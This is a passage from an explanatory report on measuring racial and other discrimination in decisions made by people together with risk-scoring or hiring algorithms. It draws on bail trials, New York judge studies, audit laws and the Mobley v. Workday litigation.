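The split shows where a gap arises, but not whether the model made decisions more or less equal than before. If the same recruiters would have selected 38% of Group A and 30% of Group B without the model, introducing it widened the gap from 8 points to 11.8. If they would have selected 40% and 25%, the model narrowed the gap from 15 points to 11.8, even though its own recommendations were unequal.

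A full evaluation has three arms: the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model. Comparing the person alone with the person using the model shows the effect of introducing the model. Comparing the model alone with the person using it shows whether the person reduces or adds to the model's bias. Comparing the person alone with the model alone shows what would happen if the organisation replaced its staff with the model. Studies often lack one of these arms. The Allegheny County study, for example, had no screeners working without the tool.

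*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in the courts, finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to AI advice. It concludes that such advice has so far had at most modest effects on pre-trial and sentencing decisions.

### A randomised trial with judges

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran one of the few randomised trials of a risk score in a court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula combined these scores with other information to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. Race and gender were not inputs.

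The team first published an analysis in 2023. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which Imai co-wrote, compares all three arms using a slightly updated version of the data. This version covers 1,891 first arrests. The researchers left out repeat arrests because a score that a judge saw in someone's first case might influence the decision in the second.

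| Score's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Score: cash bail; judge: signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Score: signature bond; judge: cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges agreed with the score 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but they set cash bail about equally often in both halves of the trial (25.2% and 25.6% of cases). Always following the score would have meant cash bail in more than a third of cases.

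The researchers wanted to know whether the score reduced mistakes. They counted a signature bond as a mistake if the person then missed court or committed a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have done neither on a signature bond. Selective labels hide the second kind of mistake, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done otherwise.

Randomisation partly solves this problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 cases. Judges without the score give signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 behave and 150 don't. Judges with the score give them to 740 people, of whom 610 behave and 130 don't, so they make 20 fewer mistakes of the first kind. Because cases are assigned at random, each half should contain about the same, unknown number of people who would behave on a signature bond. Judges with the score give signature bonds to ten more of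 these people, so they must set unnecessary cash bail for about ten fewer. The score therefore prevents about 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases, although the total number of mistakes in either half remains unknown.

The researchers could estimate the performance of the score alone only within a range, because no court set bail by the score alone. In the half of the trial where judges did not see the score, it recommended cash bail for 195 people to whom the judge gave a signature bond. Suppose 150 of them committed no new crime. The score alone would have set unnecessary cash bail for those 150. It would also have given signature bonds to 89 people for whom the judge set cash bail, and anywhere from 0 to 89 of them may not have needed cash bail. The score alone would then have set unnecessary cash bail for between 61 and 150 more people than the judge did. The other half of the trial can narrow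 this range, because judges there gave signature bonds to some similar people.

In the actual data, the score did not significantly change judges' mistakes overall, or among white or non-white arrestees. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise, so the lack of a significant effect isn't just due to a small sample. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did, particularly for non-white arrestees. Llama 3, an open language model, also made harsher decisions than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts.

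Someone who cares much more about missed court dates than about unnecessary bail might still consider using the score alone. For missed court dates, the judges' decisions were clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond. For violent crime, the judges' decisions were clearly better even if an unnecessary cash bail was only 0.35 times as bad. The researchers found no weighting from 0.01 to 100 at which the score alone was clearly better.

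The results cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. Their definition of a mistake also does not account for whether cash bail would have prevented the misconduct. In their 2023 analysis, Imai and colleagues separated people who would offend only if released on a signature bond from those who would offend either way, but making that distinction requires stronger assumptions.

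The trial can show whether a score changed the number of mistakes about each racial group, but it can't measure the gap in error rates between groups. Calculating that gap requires the total number of people in each group who would have behaved well, which the trial does not reveal.

### Using strict and lenient judges

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimated that missing total from differences between judges. Courts in New York City assign judges to shifts by rotation, and defendants generally appear soon after arrest, so whether someone gets a strict or lenient judge is nearly random. Because of this quasi-random assignment, judges who work at the same court and time see similar defendants on average.

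The researchers wanted to compare how often judges released white and black defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, meaning whether they would miss court or be arrested again if released.

1. For each judge, calculate the share of white defendants the judge released and the share of those released who went on to miss court or be arrested again.
2. Compare these figures across judges. Suppose judges who release 80% of white defendants see 20% of them misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 25% misbehave.
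3. Extend the pattern to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Here, 30% of all white defendants would misbehave. Repeat the calculation for black defendants.
4. Use these totals to work out how each judge treated people with the same misconduct potential.

The table shows the last step for one judge, assuming that the third step gave 30% for white defendants and 40% for black defendants.

| | White | Black |
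|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 780 (78%) | 690 (69%) |
| Released and misbehaved | 150 | 180 |
| Released and behaved | 630 | 510 |
| Would misbehave if released (estimated) | 300 | 400 |
| Would behave if released (estimated) | 700 | 600 |
| Release rate among those who would misbehave | 50% | 45% |
| Release rate among those who would behave | 90% | 85% |

The judge's release rates differ by 9 points, but among people with the same misconduct potential they differ by 5. The other 4 points reflect the difference in average risk.

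Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, decided by 268 judges. The release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for black defendants in the same court at the same time. Among defendants with equal misconduct potential, the gap was 4.2 points. By the most conservative estimate, 87% of judges contributed to the gap. The gap was larger among strict judges and judges who saw relatively few black defendants.

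Researchers often instead compare defendants with similar criminal records. When Arnold and colleagues controlled for criminal record, the gap fell from 4.2 points to 3.5. They regard the lower figure as misleading because earlier policing has made the records unequal, and a judge may discriminate by giving them too much weight. Controlling for the record leaves this part of the disparity out of the estimate.

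These New York judges typically received a release recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the 4.2 points measure the judges and the checklist together. To separate the two, an auditor would also need to know what the checklist recommended in each case.

The method depends on the third step, where the researchers have to assume that the pattern among lenient judges continues up to a release rate of 100%, because no judge releases everyone. They tried several ways of extending the pattern and reached similar results. They also treat recorded misconduct as actual misconduct, so the method may understate discrimination if police arrest black defendants more readily.

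### Applying the method to an algorithm

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), the same economists, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, tested an algorithm on the same New York cases. They trained it to predict misconduct from the current charge and criminal history, without race, ethnicity or gender, and had it recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges had released.

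Testing the algorithm takes an extra step because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges detained. For each judge, the researchers counted the released defendants who had misbehaved and whom the algorithm had recommended for release. They then extended those counts to the imaginary judge who releases everyone.

The algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for black defendants with the same misconduct potential, nearly twice the judges' gap. A simpler model, similar to the risk tools that courts use, had a gap of 6.7 points. Both models had these gaps even though their data did not include race.

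This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that ranking New York defendants by risk could benefit black and Hispanic defendants most. That calculation allowed the number of people in jail to fall, while this algorithm detained as many people as the judges did.

Most of the algorithm's racial gap in release rates came from defendants who would have misbehaved. The published estimates imply that it would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the black defendants. Among defendants who would have behaved, the difference was small and not statistically significant. An auditor who checked only whether black defendants were wrongly labelled as risky could therefore have missed most of the gap.

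Without a correction for selective labels, a calculation using only released defendants understated the gap by just 1.2 points. New York released nearly three-quarters of defendants, so a minority of outcomes were missing. An employer that interviews one applicant in fifty has far less information for estimating how the rest would have done.

The method requires that decision-makers receive similar cases but differ in how often they say yes, and that the organisation can observe an outcome for the people they accept. Some benefits offices and hospitals could meet these conditions. Employers usually couldn't, because one recruiter often handles all the applicants for a job.

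### Discrimination inherited from earlier stages

Even an employer whose model and recruiters ignore race can perpetuate earlier discrimination. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) separates *direct* discrimination, a response to a person's group, from *systemic* discrimination, which reaches a decision through information that other people's discrimination has shaped. Total discrimination is the two combined. In one of the paper's examples, biased policing gives black applicants more criminal records, so an employer who applies the same rule about records to everyone will reject black applicants more often than others who are equally qualified.

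Suppose two groups of equally able people look for their first job, and employers hire 30% of Group A and 20% of Group B. Later, they all apply to another employer, which interviews 50% of applicants with experience and 10% of those without, regardless of group. It interviews 22% of Group A and 18% of Group B. All of this 4-point gap is systemic, and a paired-résumé test of this employer would not detect it because the test gives both applicants the same experience.

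Bohren and colleagues designed an *iterated audit*, which extends the résumé test over several rounds of hiring to detect how discrimination in one round affects the next. In their first field experiment, employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which reduced those workers' chances of gaining the experience that later employers valued highly. Their second showed how differences in the language of recommendation letters for men and women can lead to unequal hiring in science and technology.

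The New York method captures some inherited discrimination, since a gap can still count as discrimination when the defendants' records differ. It leaves out discrimination that affected misconduct itself. For example, if unfair treatment in the housing market makes someone more likely to miss a court date, the method treats the extra risk as a legitimate difference.

### Are algorithms easier to audit and correct?

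Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. Courts find human decisions hard to judge because an employer can offer many reasons for rejecting someone, and judges and jurors must then assess competing statistics and claims about what the job requires. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant, rerun the algorithm and see whether the result changes, as Collier did at St George's.

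A written rule can be even clearer evidence. The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV* (2026) describes a case against iTutorGroup, a company that recruited online tutors. Its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A recruiter could have applied the same age limits without leaving a written rule. The company settled with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for $365,000 in 2023.

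Algorithms may also be easier to correct. In tests of the hospital software described earlier, changing the target removed most of the racial gap. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) corrects the inputs instead. Suppose black defendants have on average half a conviction more than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and a model adds 4 points of risk for each conviction. That input alone raises black defendants' average score by 2 points relative to those white defendants. The method estimates the difference in each input, here half a conviction, and subtracts it before training the model.

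A conventional model gave black defendants in New York scores 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. A new method that corrects for the missing outcomes of detained defendants eliminated this gap and reduced the average squared error by 12.1%. The gain in accuracy came from that correction, so it isn't evidence that fairness adjustments generally improve predictions.

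The correction may be illegal. It uses race to adjust the inputs, so two defendants with identical records can receive different scores. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as disparate treatment, while using the uncorrected model could lead to liability for disparate impact.

People can be audited too, though. The 2022 study measured discrimination by individual judges without access to their thoughts. The study also simulated quotas that would require judges to release black and white defendants with equal misconduct potential at the same rate. In the simulation, applying the quotas to the most discriminatory judges cut the average disparity by 36%, and applying them to every judge almost eliminated it. Judges might not accept such quotas, but a lack of measurements would not prevent their use.

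The advantage of algorithms also depends on the kind of access that Obermeyer and colleagues had and most outside auditors lack. Parents who applied for Dutch childcare benefit could not rerun the model that selected them. Even with full access, rerunning a model reveals nothing about the operators who use it. In the worked example, correcting the model perfectly would still leave a gap of 5.2 points.

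A model is easier to audit than a person if its owner keeps the records and lets investigators see them. A system in which people and a model make decisions together is still as hard to audit as the people who operate it. A correction to a model's bias can also fail once the model is in use, as Amsterdam found when Smart Check's bias changed direction.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, as Gao and colleagues note. An independent auditor must test each tool every year, and employers must tell candidates that they use it. The auditor must calculate an *impact ratio*, the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces selection rates with the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's rules require ratios by sex, by race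 and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but do not set a minimum ratio.

The rules allow an auditor to count either the applicants whom the tool classified favourably or those who moved forward in the hiring process. In the worked example, the first count gives Group B an impact ratio of 80% and the second gives 71%. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this generally means the tool's output must outweigh every other factor or overrule a human conclusion. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several may therefore avoid the audit, even if its recruiters follow the score nearly every time.

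The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

US anti-discrimination law applies whether or not a city requires an audit, but it doesn't prescribe a single calculation. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement applied equally to everyone but excluded many black workers, and the diploma had little to do with job performance. Arnold and colleagues infer that an ideal statistical test would compare people with the same relevant potential, such as equally productive workers, which an impact ratio does not do.

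The most prominent test of these laws for AI hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

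In May 2025 the court let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over nationwide. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the judge found a sufficient allegation of a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. According to HR Dive, Workday has argued that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims.

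On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to dismiss more recent claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, but she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. These rulings decide which claims can go ahead, not whether Workday's software discriminated.

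Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. Software can contribute to a gap without making the decisions, however. In the worked example, operators made every decision, yet more than half of the gap came from the model. The example also shows a difficulty for the applicants, which is that employers using the same recommendations can end up with different gaps because their recruiters may treat those recommendations differently. To establish how much Workday's software contributed, the two sides would need its recommendations and each employer's final decisions. New York's impact ratios would help little with the claims about age and disability, because the city's audits don't cover either.

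### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure depends largely on which records an organisation keeps and whether it can run an experiment.

| Measure | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap or impact ratio | Each person's group and decision | Differences in qualifications; whether the model or the operator caused the gap |
| Error-rate gap | Groups, decisions and true outcomes for everyone | Errors in the recorded outcomes; outcomes of people who were turned down |
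| Paired-résumé test | Matched applications and the resulting decisions | Discrimination that shaped real applicants' records; operators, if only the model is tested |
| Override rates by direction | Groups, the advice shown and final decisions | The model's own bias; legitimate information known only to operators |
| Wrong switches and weight of advice | First answer, advice and final answer, plus the correct answer for wrong switches | Unequal treatment, unless calculated for each group |
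| Split between model and operators | Groups, recommendations and final decisions | What operators would do without the model; the result depends on the order of calculation |
| Randomised access to advice | Random assignment, decisions and outcomes for people released or accepted | Total errors in each arm; exact performance of the model alone |
| Comparison of strict and lenient decision-makers | Near-random assignment, many decisions and outcomes for people released or accepted | Bias in the recorded outcomes; errors in extending the pattern to people always turned down |
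| Iterated audit | Matched applications over several rounds of decisions | Discrimination that began before the first round |
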